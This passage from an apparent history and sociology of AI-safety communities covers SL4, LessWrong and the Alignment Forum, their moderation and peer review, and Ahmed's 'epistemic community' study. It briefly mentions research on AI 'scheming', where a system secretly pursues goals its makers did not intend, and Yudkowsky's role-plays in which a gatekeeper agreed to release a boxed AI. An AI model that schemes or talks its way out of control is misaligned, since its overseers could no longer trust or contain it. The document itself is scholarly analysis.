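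Citation counts can miss personal connections, even among the most cited papers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) studies 94 papers, starting from four "seed papers" on alignment with more than 1,000 citations each. None of the four comes from the early circles, but Paul Christiano, first author of the oldest (2017), had already written a paper with Yudkowsky after the workshop of November 2012.

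A later citation of an early text is good evidence that the text reached somebody, and many such citations are evidence of wide influence, but they are poor evidence that a network existed when the text was written. An author may cite a pioneer out of courtesy after reaching the same idea independently, and nobody can tell from the citation whether the pioneer had colleagues or wrote alone. Chubin quotes a remark by the sociologist David Edge that a specialty may have done its best work by the time anyone studies it. Late citations have the same problem of timing, and they share the bias towards successful ideas that Harvey criticised.

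Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued on SL4 in June 2006. A researcher who cites Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk today cites a 2008 book, and the reference doesn't show that the argument took place. Acknowledgements would help more than references, because authors often use them to thank people who commented on a draft. But authors choose whom to thank, and may leave out an opponent whose objections improved the text.

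## Records of moderation, invitation and refusal

Hibbard could argue with Yudkowsky on SL4 because Yudkowsky, who owned the list, allowed it. In August 2006, about two months after their exchange, Yudkowsky banned another critic, Richard Loosemore. Deciding who may take part in a conversation is the simplest kind of gatekeeping. A group also decides which members deserve prestige, and an established discipline decides whether the group's work counts as research.

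In Price's account of an invisible college, the scientists who received preprints were also the ones whom their peers respected and whose papers the journals printed. On the Extropians list, SL4 and LessWrong, someone could post for years without impressing anybody, and a member whom the others greatly admired could be unknown to academics.

### Editors and the authors they choose

Before she wrote her book, Crane studied how scientific journals select what they publish in her article "The Gatekeepers of Science" (1967). According to Pontille and Torny's *From Manuscript Evaluation to Article Valuation* (2015), its main result was that, across disciplines, the diversity of a journal's authors' institutions depended strongly on the diversity of its chief editors' institutions. If the editors came from a handful of universities, the authors tended to as well.

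Editors might favour people they know, or they might prefer the methods and style they learned in their own departments. Hiding authors' names would stop favours for friends, but not the preference for familiar methods. The leading journal in Crane's discipline, the *American Sociological Review*, had begun in June 1955 to send papers to its assistant editors without names or institutions. In 1967 the American Sociological Association extended the practice to all its journals.

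Later researchers got mixed results when they tested how much authors' names matter, according to Snodgrass's *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*. Between 1948 and 1956 the *Physical Review* accepted 91 per cent of papers from physicists in the foremost departments and 72 per cent from those at other universities. Either the referees favoured famous departments or the famous departments sent better papers. The economist Rebecca Blank ran an experiment that could separate these explanations. For two years the *American Economic Review* removed the author's name from every other paper it received. Authors at the top departments and at the lowest-ranked institutions did about as well either way. Most authors in between had lower acceptance rates when referees could not see their names, in some cases by more than seven percentage points.

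Uchida (2025) found a different pattern at an international conference, where each of 657 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Hiding the names narrowed the gaps between students and other authors and between higher-ranked and lower-ranked institutions. Judged by citations and publication five years later, the papers chosen by reviewers who could not see the names were similar in quality to those chosen by reviewers who could. So names influence referees, though whom they help seems to vary by field.

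Outside refereeing is also a fairly recent custom. Pontille and Torny describe mid-twentieth-century sociology journals as judging manuscripts almost entirely in-house. When Crane's rural sociologists sent papers to such journals, a small group of editors from their own discipline judged the work, so the contrast with a moderated mailing list is less stark. But few of those editors would have specialised in how farmers adopt new methods, whereas the owner of SL4 had strong opinions about its main subject.

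### Who could post

Each of the circles had an entry rule, which the table compares with that of the biochemists' exchange groups.

| Group | Condition for taking part | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| NIH exchange groups, 1961–1967 | Research in the area, and a nomination or application | A chairman, usually a leading scientist |
| Extropians, early 1990s | Paid membership | The list's organisers |
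| Singularitarians, 1999 | A wish to bring about the Singularity quickly | Yudkowsky |
| SL4, from 2000 | Keeping to advanced topics | Yudkowsky and volunteer moderators |
| LessWrong, recent years | A first contribution that meets the forum's standards | The forum's moderators |

Only the biochemists' rule depended on what a person had published or where they worked. The Extropians' fee kept out people with a casual interest more than people who knew little. Members of the list were interested in measuring prestige, though, and in the early 1990s they could trade shares in one another's reputations on a play-money market called the Hawthorne Exchange. The prices recorded members' esteem for one another, the kind of information Crane had to collect by post, but they reflected only the opinions of people who enjoyed that sort of game.

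SL4's rules were mostly about subject matter. Yudkowsky gave a few volunteers the title of "list sniper" and the power to order subscribers to drop a thread. A journal editor does much the same when rejecting a paper as outside the journal's scope, but does it before anyone else has read the paper, whereas an SL4 thread had usually been running for days when a sniper stopped it.

LessWrong's moderators check each newcomer's first post or comment for quality and fit with the forum's standards, which include charity towards opponents and reasoning in probabilities. They became stricter in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had brought in many new writers. Because the standards cover manners as well as reasoning, a computer science professor who dismissed AI risk in two scornful sentences might be turned away, while a student who made a weak case for it politely and at length might be let in.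 Members' votes then decide who gains standing.

### The ban on Richard Loosemore

Loosemore had worked in AI and cognitive science. He and Yudkowsky were arguing about research on biases in human judgement when Yudkowsky banned him, which in effect ended the argument. Most scientists take seriously the convention that nobody should judge a case in which they are involved, and a journal editor who shut out a critic in this way would break it. SL4 had no such convention, and subscribers who thought the ban unfair could only complain or leave.

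Loosemore kept writing about AI elsewhere. In 2014 he presented a paper at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American scientific society for AI. He criticized a standard example in the literature on AI risk, in which a machine ordered to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of a pleasure-inducing drug. Loosemore argued that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity could not misread the order so badly. Yudkowsky's side answered that the machine might understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they had actually built into it.

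In May 2015 Loosemore posted the argument on LessWrong, and a long debate followed in the comments. Yudkowsky had already warned the forum's readers against spending time on him. Although the 2006 ban had shut Loosemore out of one list, he could still post his main criticism of Yudkowsky's ideas on the successor forum. Price's scientists could similarly leave a colleague off the list for preprints while journals went on printing his papers. Loosemore's case also shows that entry differs from prestige, because he could post on LessWrong but had little chance of persuading readers whom its most respected member had told to ignore him.

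### The AI Alignment Forum

In 2018 the team behind LessWrong opened the AI Alignment Forum, replacing a smaller forum that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had run for mathematical work. Anyone can read it, but only members can post or comment there directly. Everything they write there also appears on LessWrong, where any user can reply. Members and moderators can promote a good post or comment from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum, so a non-member's work can appear there too.

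*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that candidates for membership of the Alignment Forum must first earn "significant trust" from existing members. The forum advises candidates to write a lot of excellent material on alignment and post it to LessWrong. Moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. This is stricter in one respect than the biochemists' rule, because candidates must have done good work that existing members have already read.

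This comes closest to Price's select group of anything the three circles produced, because a small number of active researchers within a single research area choose their successors by judging candidates' work.

The Alignment Forum least resembles an invisible college in its members' access to information. Price's scientists joined a college partly to hear news early. Anyone can read on LessWrong, at the same moment, everything that members read on the Forum, so membership confers prestige and a place to write but no early access to news. That comes from private contact. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities rarely publish in the usual machine learning venues, and the first reason they gave him was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." This plainly describes a closed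 network of colleagues, though the scientists Crane studied also published.

Hiring relies on the same contacts. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that strangers need checking and that hiring someone he already knows is "just so much easier". Funding comes from few sources too. Since January 2024 one foundation, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into groups concerned with advanced AI. It also provides most of Transformer's funding, so the article criticises a network that Transformer itself belongs to.

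Training programmes are now another point of entry. One of them, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, pairs beginners with experienced mentors, who fill part of the role that thesis supervisors had for newcomers to rural sociology. Applications grew about twentyfold in three years. The programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, whereas no mailing list turned away most of those who applied.

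### Journals and reports without outside referees

The circles also had their own publications. The Extropians had *Extropy*, which the movement's founders edited. In 1998 the World Transhumanist Association's circle started the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which did use referees. Hanson published an economist's criticism of Vinge's Singularity there that year. Transhumanists edited the journal, though, and a sceptical computer scientist would probably have seen it as the movement's own publication.

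The Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's long works itself, and its successor later published a series of technical reports. The institute's researchers criticised one another's drafts and sent some papers to academic workshops, but nobody outside had to approve a report before it came out. Crane treats founding a journal to escape the judgement of other areas as typical of a school. The institute could reply that before 2010 hardly any journal had referees who knew the subject, so there was little outside judgement to escape.

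LessWrong later added a kind of post-publication review. Each winter since 2019, members have written reviews of an earlier year's posts and voted on which have lasted, and the team has printed some of the winners as books. Waiting a year removes some of the effect of fashion, but the reviewers are still members of the forum and are likely to favor posts that persuaded them at first.

### Referees or commenters

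Researchers in AI safety have long argued about whether they need ordinary peer review. One defender of it, a doctoral student at Oxford who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent, argued that a referee can hold up a paper until the author deals with an objection, whereas a forum post stays up whatever anybody writes beneath it. The student added that hardly anyone follows a dispute six replies down, and that commenters may know little about the subject and tend to share the author's assumptions.

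The student thought that weak claims could win acceptance when somebody posts an intuitive argument, others call it interesting, and after enough repetition people start building on it as though it were established. The student's example was the belief that a very capable system would probably kill everyone even if its makers had trained it only to imitate people. At the time, the student knew of no refereed paper or academic book that defended this belief.

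An obvious reply is that referees would have prevented the field from starting, because in 2000 nobody in a university would have approved a paper on hostile superintelligence. The student answered that people can investigate a claim without accepting it, so researchers could explore whatever they liked on a forum as long as governments and funders waited for a refereed version before acting on it. This is a sensible division of labour, but it assumes that researchers will write the refereed version, and many don't.

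Those on the other side mostly argue that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Transformer's writer, who is otherwise critical, grants that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host detailed, quick and fair-minded discussions seldom found in traditional venues. Refereeing in computer science is unpaid, and enough overworked reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a major conference, has condemned the practice in its ethics rules.

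Evidence on how peer review works makes it look even worse. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports that over five years the journal *Science* accepted 6.1 per cent of submissions, and that its own editors rejected about 83 per cent before outside review, so staff editors made nearly nine in ten of the rejections. The acceptance rate was 11.6 per cent for corresponding authors at the most prestigious institutions and 3.4 per cent for those at the least prestigious. The difference may partly reflect the quality of the papers, but an author with no institution would still have had little reason to expect acceptance.

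Snodgrass also describes an experiment by Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci. They took 12 published articles by psychologists at prestigious departments, invented new names and institutions for the authors, and sent each article back to the journal that had printed it. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, many for "serious methodological flaws". Peters and Ceci suspected a bias towards famous departments. But a journal that rejects four papers in five would reject about seven of any nine by chance, so the experiment may mostly show that referees disagree with one another.

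Forum criticism has a similar problem. LessWrong's writers often use pseudonyms, which hide their universities better than most journals do, but a pseudonym with a long record influences readers as a famous name would. Readers also see the name and the score together. An experiment like Uchida's, with names hidden at random, would be quite feasible there and would show how much a post's reception depends on its author.

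Hibbard's objection to Yudkowsky's draft is a small test of what open criticism achieves. He raised it in public well before the book came out, which was faster and more open than a referee's report, but the published chapter kept the criticism of his proposal. An editor might have obliged Yudkowsky to answer the objection in print, whereas on SL4 he could decide for himself whether he had already answered it.

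Refereeing would not necessarily have protected the circles from their own enthusiasm either. In a paper quoted in Transformer, researchers compare current work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend, with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language. They argue that in both cases a close group of hopeful or worried people read too much into what it saw. Yet the ape researchers did publish in refereed journals, and *Science* printed the first major report on a signing chimpanzee in 1969. Critics who did not share their hopes later discredited many of their claims.

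The independence of critics seems to matter more than whether they write before or after publication. Pontille and Torny note that journals have long printed commentary on articles, and that readers have recently gained a larger part in judging them. A forum works in much the same way, provided that some of its readers start from different premises. LessWrong had a few such readers, including Hanson and Karnofsky, but moderation and voting together made it uncomfortable for newcomers who thought the whole subject absurd.

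### How academics saw the circles

Academics mostly stayed away. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI systems at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Two or three interviews cannot establish what a discipline thinks, but these academics work on related subjects and would have heard what their colleagues said.

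LessWrong's posts on transhumanism and on itself made matters worse, as did its history of endorsing claims without much support, such as the idea that AI systems will be perfectly rational agents. Krueger wrote that posts of this sort led some established researchers to conclude that its members were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and feel very sure. Referees judge papers one at a time, but a sceptical professor who glanced at LessWrong was more likely to judge everyone on it by the strangest post they saw.

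Opinion has since changed a lot. In 2022, AAAI's *AI Magazine* published a peer-reviewed article arguing that sufficiently advanced AI agents of a certain type would very likely kill everyone under certain conditions. Roytburg and Miller found thousands of papers on safety and ethics at the main conferences. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have no shortage of students who want to work on it.

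Academics have accepted the subject more readily than they have accepted the people who first argued about it. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to the study of AI systems' inner workings ignore mainstream conferences and so keep "rediscovering" methods that others published years ago. A supervisor or a good referee is supposed to catch such gaps. Some of those specialists have taken up the same work, partly because it attracts students and grants.

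The circles therefore had gatekeepers almost from the start. A list owner and later a team of moderators decided who could speak, and members decided whom to admire, by standards such as careful argument and seriousness about the future. Until the 2010s, people who doubted that superintelligent machines were worth worrying about made hardly any of these decisions. By contrast, Crane's rural sociologists had to satisfy editors who may have had no interest in hybrid corn.

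## Interviews and fieldwork on AI safety as an epistemic community

Most academics kept away from LessWrong, but a few began to study the groups around it. In spring 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton University, began tracing the origins and funding of the AI safety field. She had previously done fieldwork in Beijing on how technology firms and the Chinese government were building a social credit system. According to a talk announcement from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, she worked with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Their paper, "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", appeared in the online journal *First Monday* in 2024.

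The paper's main claim is that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They were drawn together by an interest in existential risk and in the newer ideas of effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and longtermism is a concern for the very distant future of humanity. Members of the community now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and the team argues that this gives them lasting influence on how the world discusses AI.

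### How the team worked

For *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed 2023), the team read the founding texts on existential risk and followed their links to effective altruism and longtermism. They then listed the research, fellowships, community groups and institutions that funders were paying for, and described the overall pattern of this funding. Ahmed also went to a talk by Sam Bowman, a computer scientist at New York University who was on leave at the AI company Anthropic. Bowman pointed out that most advocates of AI safety came from these communities, and this observation became central to the research.

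The essay mentions no interviews and no long stay among the people it describes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, still calls it an "ethnography", a word anthropologists usually reserve for work based on months or years spent with a group. Documents and grants are a good guide to what a community publishes and funds, but they reveal little about which published opinions its members privately doubt or whom they call first with a new result. Crane's questionnaire was designed to find out about contacts of that kind.

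The team began mapping the field in 2022, while the FTX Future Fund, a charitable offshoot of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, was making large grants to effective altruist and AI safety groups. The fund closed that November, when the exchange went bankrupt, so some of what the team found may have been short-lived.

### The four sites

The paper first examines online community-building, which covers web forums and career advice. In the typical route into the field that Ahmed describes, someone reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), looks for other people who take it seriously, and finds LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the Alignment Forum. The charity 80,000 Hours then offers career advice and points the newcomer towards jobs, such as alignment work at OpenAI. LessWrong had recruited for Yudkowsky's institute in much the same way, but by the 2020s the field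 had many employers. Ahmed adds that a growing number of newcomers have no connection to effective altruism. They still have to pass through institutions that effective altruists shaped, so she thinks they pick up the field's habits without necessarily sharing its beliefs.

Forecasting is the second site. Organisations hire professional forecasters to predict, for example, when an AI model will reach a given score on a test. If a model reaches it sooner than predicted, some people in the field take this as a sign that AI is improving faster than anyone can make it safe, and conclude that safety research needs more money. The reasoning is sound if they would also accept less money when a model reaches the score later than predicted; otherwise, the forecasts can only push spending up. Ahmed gives no example of a model arriving late, so her account doesn't settle whether they would.

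The third site is research, which Ahmed divides into four kinds of work. Some researchers watch for unexpected abilities as models grow, and others try to align models with human values. A third group tries to make systems withstand rare disasters, such as a market crash caused by automated trading. The last kind, "systemic safety", concerns the setting in which people use a system, including privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic bias. These topics are also central to AI ethics, which makes it harder to argue that safety researchers care only about distant catastrophes.

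Prize competitions, the fourth site, invite people to submit code or papers in answer to a technical challenge, and the winners share up to $1 million. Some are run by AI safety charities. The team noticed that organisers increasingly attached them to academic computer science conferences, to help bring safety into the mainstream of the discipline. Prizes attract papers from people with no previous tie to the field, whereas people in the research area Crane studied usually formed ties first, often through a thesis supervisor.

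These findings show that the four activities are connected, but they are weaker evidence of a single community. The team found the sites partly by following money from funders with similar aims, so some connection between them was guaranteed. A better test would be to count the people active at more than one site. This would show, for example, whether most prize winners also wrote on the forums or entered once and left, in which case the competitions would have little more than an audience.

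### Two concepts in one paper

The paper combines two ideas with similar names and different purposes. The political scientist Peter Haas, in *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a special issue on international policy, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge". Its members can come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

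1. Values that give them a reason to act.
2. Beliefs about what causes the problems in their area, and so about which policies would help.
3. Standards for judging whether a claim is true.
4. A common policy enterprise, meaning practices directed at a set of problems, presumably because they think this will improve human welfare.

Haas wanted to explain why governments with different interests sometimes adopt the same policy. He argued that when ministers are uncertain about a problem, such as the thinning of the ozone layer, they turn to specialists, whose interpretation shapes what the ministers think their country's interests are. If the specialists then gain posts in government departments and international bodies, their influence becomes permanent.

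The term "epistemic culture" comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who did fieldwork in a molecular biology laboratory and a high-energy physics laboratory. Kruse and Silvast, in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, an article that is not about AI alignment, quote her 1999 definition of epistemic cultures as "cultures that create and warrant knowledge". To warrant a claim is to give people grounds for accepting it. Knorr Cetina was less interested in particular findings than in the instruments, methods and approaches that scientists use to produce them. She called these machineries, and different ones would have produced different knowledge.

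Haas's concept is about who advises governments and why governments listen, while Knorr Cetina's is about how people come to know things, whether or not outsiders listen to them. The *First Monday* paper, citing a 2022 work by Hendrik Schopmans, defines an epistemic community as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This definition keeps two of Haas's four shared features but drops recognised expertise, so it is closer to Knorr Cetina's concept, though it uses Haas's term. It suits a group whose expertise outsiders dispute, but a reader who knows Haas could take the label to mean that the members are acknowledged experts, a claim the paper was partly written to question.

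### Haas's conditions and the three circles

The Extropians and SL4 do not meet the first condition of Haas's definition, because nobody outside the two groups recognised their members as experts on the dangers of AI. The table covers each of the other conditions and adds the later field for comparison.

| Haas's condition | Extropians and SL4 | LessWrong to 2012 | AI safety, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
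| Recognised expertise | A few doctorates, no standing on AI risk | Much the same | Professors and company researchers |
| Shared values | Split between hurry and caution | Mainly a commitment to reasoning well | Preventing catastrophe |
| Shared causal beliefs | Disputed by Hibbard, among others | Disputed by Hanson and Karnofsky | Partly shared |
| Shared standards of truth | Few explicit ones | Explicit norms, including the use of probabilities | Experiments, forecasts and forum arguments |
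| Common policy enterprise | Building a Friendly AI, for some SL4 members | The same, for the institute's supporters | Advising governments, among other work |
| Governments that ask for advice | None | None | Several |

Lack of influence was only part of the difference, because the Singularity Institute planned to build a safe superintelligence itself and so had little need to influence policymakers. Its goal of benefiting humanity fits the wording of Haas's fourth condition quite well, but the case lacks the uncertain policymaker who starts the process Haas describes.

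By 2023 policymakers had become involved. The British government held its first AI Safety Summit that November. Ahmed also points to a White House order issued shortly before, which used the Defense Production Act, a law meant for wartime supply, to govern the most powerful models. She connects this with leading figures in AI safety, who had long wanted the government to track who was amassing large amounts of computing power. In April 2024 the US government made Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's former co-author, head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute. This is the kind of appointment Haas meant by specialists making their influence permanent.

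The community's influence on policy was less permanent than it looked. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks, in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the White House order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Haas had expected such limits. In his special issue, John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped plan the post-war economy suggests that experts get their way mainly on matters removed from "the political whirl".

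Haas also required more than influence. Of the seven expert groups in the special issue, he counted five as epistemic communities and called the other two, economists and a group of banking regulators, only "epistemic-like", even though bank regulators have plenty of expertise and power. His contributors tried to show that experts had made a difference by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. The *First Monday* team aimed at description and made no such comparison. Politicians might have become worried about AI in 2023 because they had used ChatGPT, regardless of the previous fourteen years of discussion on LessWrong.

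Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes most research on the concept for looking only at scientists and mostly at single cases. A broader reading would include lawyers, officials or programmers. It would still require authoritative expertise, so it strengthens the case for calling the later AI safety field an epistemic community more than the case for the mailing lists.

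Haas says that governments need specialists to explain how a process works and what an action would do to it, not to guess "the probability of discrete events occurring". The later field fits this description poorly. A forecast that a model will pass some test by next June, for example, is a guess about a discrete event. Yudkowsky's 2006 argument against Hibbard, that a machine trained on examples might learn something other than what its trainers meant, is much closer to what Haas described, although no government had asked for it.

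### How the circles made knowledge

Knorr Cetina's concept is easier to apply, since it doesn't require anyone to recognise the group's expertise. Kruse and Silvast show how far researchers have extended it beyond the laboratory, in an article that closes a collection of studies of midwives, occupational health services and others who pass knowledge to people outside their profession. Knorr Cetina and Werner Reichmann expected cultures to divide where specialists have long training, distinctive tools and their own funding, though. The Extropians shared none of these, but a group can have settled ways of deciding what to believe without them.

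The conversations in Yudkowsky's role-plays on SL4 stayed private, so subscribers who accepted the result were trusting that both participants were honest and that one of them had good judgement. Biologists would probably not accept a result from a colleague who withheld the procedure. A historian can describe this way of justifying a claim in detail without asking whether anyone involved had a degree.

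LessWrong had more elaborate methods, which Bill Benzon described in a reply to Ahmed's essay. He had posted on the forum for over a year and called himself a participant observer. Members ground their view of the world in Bayesian statistics, which treats a belief as a probability that evidence should raise or lower. They talk about how a finding made them "revise their priors", and Benzon thought this outlook affected how they went about their daily lives. He was less impressed by the forecasting of AI progress, which he called "epistemic theater". The expert surveys he knew of used self-selected samples, and the models looked to him like Rube Goldberg machines, needlessly elaborate devices for simple jobs.

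The taste for numbers goes back to the Extropians. In the early 1990s Hanson proposed in *Extropy* that people should settle scientific disputes by betting on them, so that the odds would show what informed people really thought. The professional forecasters of the 2020s, the second of Ahmed's sites, do something similar with better records.

All three circles therefore fit Knorr Cetina's definition, but this proves little, because the definition has no threshold and almost any group that argues regularly will have some method of deciding who is right. She also didn't mean it as a criticism, since she applied it to physicists and biologists. Ahmed's separate criticism is that the ideas behind AI safety might become an "epistemic monoculture" and crowd out other views. She took the phrase from work on "algorithmic monoculture", the situation in which many companies come to rely on the same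 few AI models.

### A space between fields

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, the sociologists' conference paper of August 2026, instead describes AI safety in its abstract as a "space between fields", where universities, AI firms, charities and governments collaborate and exchange money and prestige. The sociologists call such a place a "trading zone", a term from the historian Peter Galison, who borrowed it from trade between different peoples. Peoples who trade for long enough can develop a simple common language while remaining separate. Galison applied the idea to different kinds of physicist.

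The study has three parts: one traces collaborations between authors, another examines how organisations describe suitable candidates in job advertisements when nobody is sure what the work involves, and the third analyses technical experiments on AI. According to the abstract, the experimenters turn guesses about rogue AI into something people can observe, partly through existence proofs, which show that something can happen at least once. Yudkowsky's role-plays were crude existence proofs, since one gatekeeper agreeing to release the AI was enough to show that this could happen.

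On this account, the field's contradictions are useful because they let people with different aims work together. Ahmed's team saw groups merging, whereas the sociologists saw separate groups trading with one another. Wang (2024) supports the second view in *Contesting AI Safety*, calling safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets different communities cooperate without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and large financial damage, so a model could be safe under one and unsafe under the other. People who share little beyond the word "safety" do not have the common causal beliefs that Haas requires of an epistemic community.

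Both accounts could be right about different people. Ahmed's team found a community by looking at forums, career advice and prizes, which exist to bring people together, while the sociologists found an exchange by looking at publications and job advertisements, where institutions meet. A close core could easily exist inside a loose field. The idea of a space between fields does not suit the Extropians or SL4, though, because it needs fields on either side, and in 1998 hardly any academics or companies were working on the problem.

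Interviews show that the exchange between AI safety and AI ethics is still uneasy. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts in both fields about research on human beings, as opposed to tests on models. One participant said that in the two communities "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". Another, evidently from the safety side, said that safety research was not yet mature enough to treat human studies as a necessary part of evaluation. If that is true, safety researchers share a standard of evidence in Haas's sense, and that standard excludes human studies. Participants liked conferences that brought the two sides together, but felt that safety still dominated them because "the safety groups have money and presence".

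### Accounts from inside the community

Some of the AI safety community's closest observers were its own members. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024, that asked people in the field what would happen with advanced AI, which research might help, and what big mistakes the community had made. Answers to the last question included insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument, so some members agreed with part of the critics' case.

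The interviewer also asked people to answer from their own model of the world and to avoid deferring to others. This is a sensible way to collect independent opinions, but Crane did the reverse. She asked scientists which people had influenced them, and asking people to set influence aside hides the ties she was looking for.

The LessWrong user aog wrote in *aog's Shortform* that views on advanced AI seemed "suspiciously correlated", as if they had spread through social networks and popular writing more than through independent reasoning. aog thought this was normal because most people cannot build a useful view of the world alone. In an "intellectual scene", as aog described it, a few key thinkers produce many of the ideas, which a larger group accepts and develops, sometimes until the scene can offer full-time jobs. This is very close to Crane's picture of a few scientists who influence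 many others, though aog relied on personal impressions and Crane used a survey.

Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports from further inside, on small groups that went badly wrong. In some research groups, members put one another through "debugging", long sessions meant to find and fix faults in a person's thinking. The article describes a trainer who spent six hours breaking somebody down and then could not sleep because her own sessions had given her panic attacks. Most people in these groups were in precarious positions, with mental illness, no job or hardly enough money for rent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone who depends on a group for a home will find it hard to disagree with its leader, so these cases matter for any claim about open argument. But the magazine chose its cases to explain dysfunctional groups, so the article can't show how common such groups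 are among people who only read and write on the forum.

Academics have done little fieldwork on the rationalists themselves. At least one ethnographer has spent time with effective altruists in London, but LessWrong's regulars were only one of the groups that movement grew out of. Most of what outsiders know about the forum comes from its posts and from members who have written about it.

### Did the authors' distance shape the findings?

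Ahmed came to AI safety from research on surveillance, discrimination and the links between companies and governments, and had worked at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. The journal issue that published the paper also had a declared point of view. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, as writing that "shaping discourse about the AI industry is itself a form of power". They thought computer scientists could not say this in their own journals.

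*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorted AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they treated the other field. Among ethics papers that referred to safety, 5.5 per cent attacked its basic approach, compared with 0.9 per cent of safety papers that referred to ethics. Safety researchers might take this as evidence of hostility, but it is equally possible that they pay their critics little attention.

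Ahmed's distance from her subject seems to have led to two mistakes. She calls LessWrong an effective altruist forum, which exaggerates how unified the groups were from the start. LessWrong opened in 2009 as a site about rationality, before the effective altruism movement had its name. She also says that the idea of safety behind the British summit concerns a future "hundreds of years from now", which makes the groups' fears sound more remote than they were. Vinge told readers in 1993 to expect superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and many people at the summit were worried about the next decade or two.

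Neither slip undermines the main claim, which people closer to the subject support. Bowman was working in the field when he made his point about its majority. Benzon said he was "in broad agreement" with Ahmed's conclusions after more than a year on LessWrong, though he disliked the forum's ideology and so was hardly neutral. The user who noticed the correlated opinions was writing for other members. Being an outsider can also help, as it did for Knorr Cetina in physics and biology. Her questions were useful because physicists take their own methods for granted. Unlike Ahmed's team, though, she spent long periods in the laboratories.

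When someone shared the opening of the *First Monday* paper on LessWrong, the few comments were about its long paragraphs. One reader of Ahmed's essay accused the whole field of caring more about imaginary space colonists than about people whom the police had wrongly raided. Another expected newcomers, such as computer security experts and the British prime minister, to quickly outnumber longtime members and change the community's character. If that happens, studying the community's origins will explain less and less about what it does.

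Ahmed's team argues that people need to understand the culture in order to evaluate its claims, which is reasonable when much of the evidence comes from the culture's own forecasts and experiments. A defender could also object that an idea's origin does not show whether it is true, but the team does not claim that it does. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* addresses the same worry by proposing a code of conduct under which researchers would normally share their materials publicly, which Yudkowsky did not do with his private role-plays. Outsiders could then check claims that members currently accept on trust and reputation.

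### From the 2020s back to the 1990s

The *First Monday* paper dates the rise of the community to the early 2000s, after the Extropians' best-documented years. Of the paper's four sites, only the forums existed in a recognisable form in 1998, though Hanson had proposed scientific bets and there were a handful of papers. Prizes and career advice came only with wealthy funders. Following grants, as the team did, would turn up almost nothing on the Extropians list, because its members paid for the list and worked on other things.

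The founding ideas had changed too. Effective altruism did not exist when Yudkowsky drew up the Singularitarians' charter in 1999, which asked members to hurry towards superintelligence. Wang traces the culture of AI safety back to transhumanism and to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people. This history of ideas doesn't show that people in 1960, 1998 and 2023 belonged to one group.

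*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of LessWrong's posts on AI risk from 2021 to 2023, found that members turned sharply towards tangible dangers after the release of ChatGPT, and that the release of GPT-4 pushed them a little further. It concluded that one community had shifted its attention rather than split into camps. If a single product launch could change members' concerns that much, observations from the 2020s are weak evidence about what subscribers thought and did in the 1990s.

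Fieldwork on the 2020s can still suggest what to look for in the archives. A historian who has read Ahmed might check whether Extropians made predictions and recorded how they turned out, or whether newcomers adopted the regulars' vocabulary. Interviews with former subscribers would also help if the interviewer checked their memories against the messages, since people who became famous for warning about AI may forget that they once wanted to speed it up. Some of the witnesses have died, including Finney in 2014 and Vinge in 2024.

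## School, subculture and intellectual movement as rival labels

In 1985 Chubin listed fifteen terms that researchers had used for scientific communities, from "cluster" and "problem domain" to "theory group", and thought that none except perhaps "invisible college" had come into general use. His list includes "social circle" and "school of thought" but not "subculture" or "movement", presumably because those two come from the sociology of city life and of political protest. Any of these four labels could describe the Extropians, SL4 or LessWrong, but each has a definition that the groups might not meet.

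### The marks of a school

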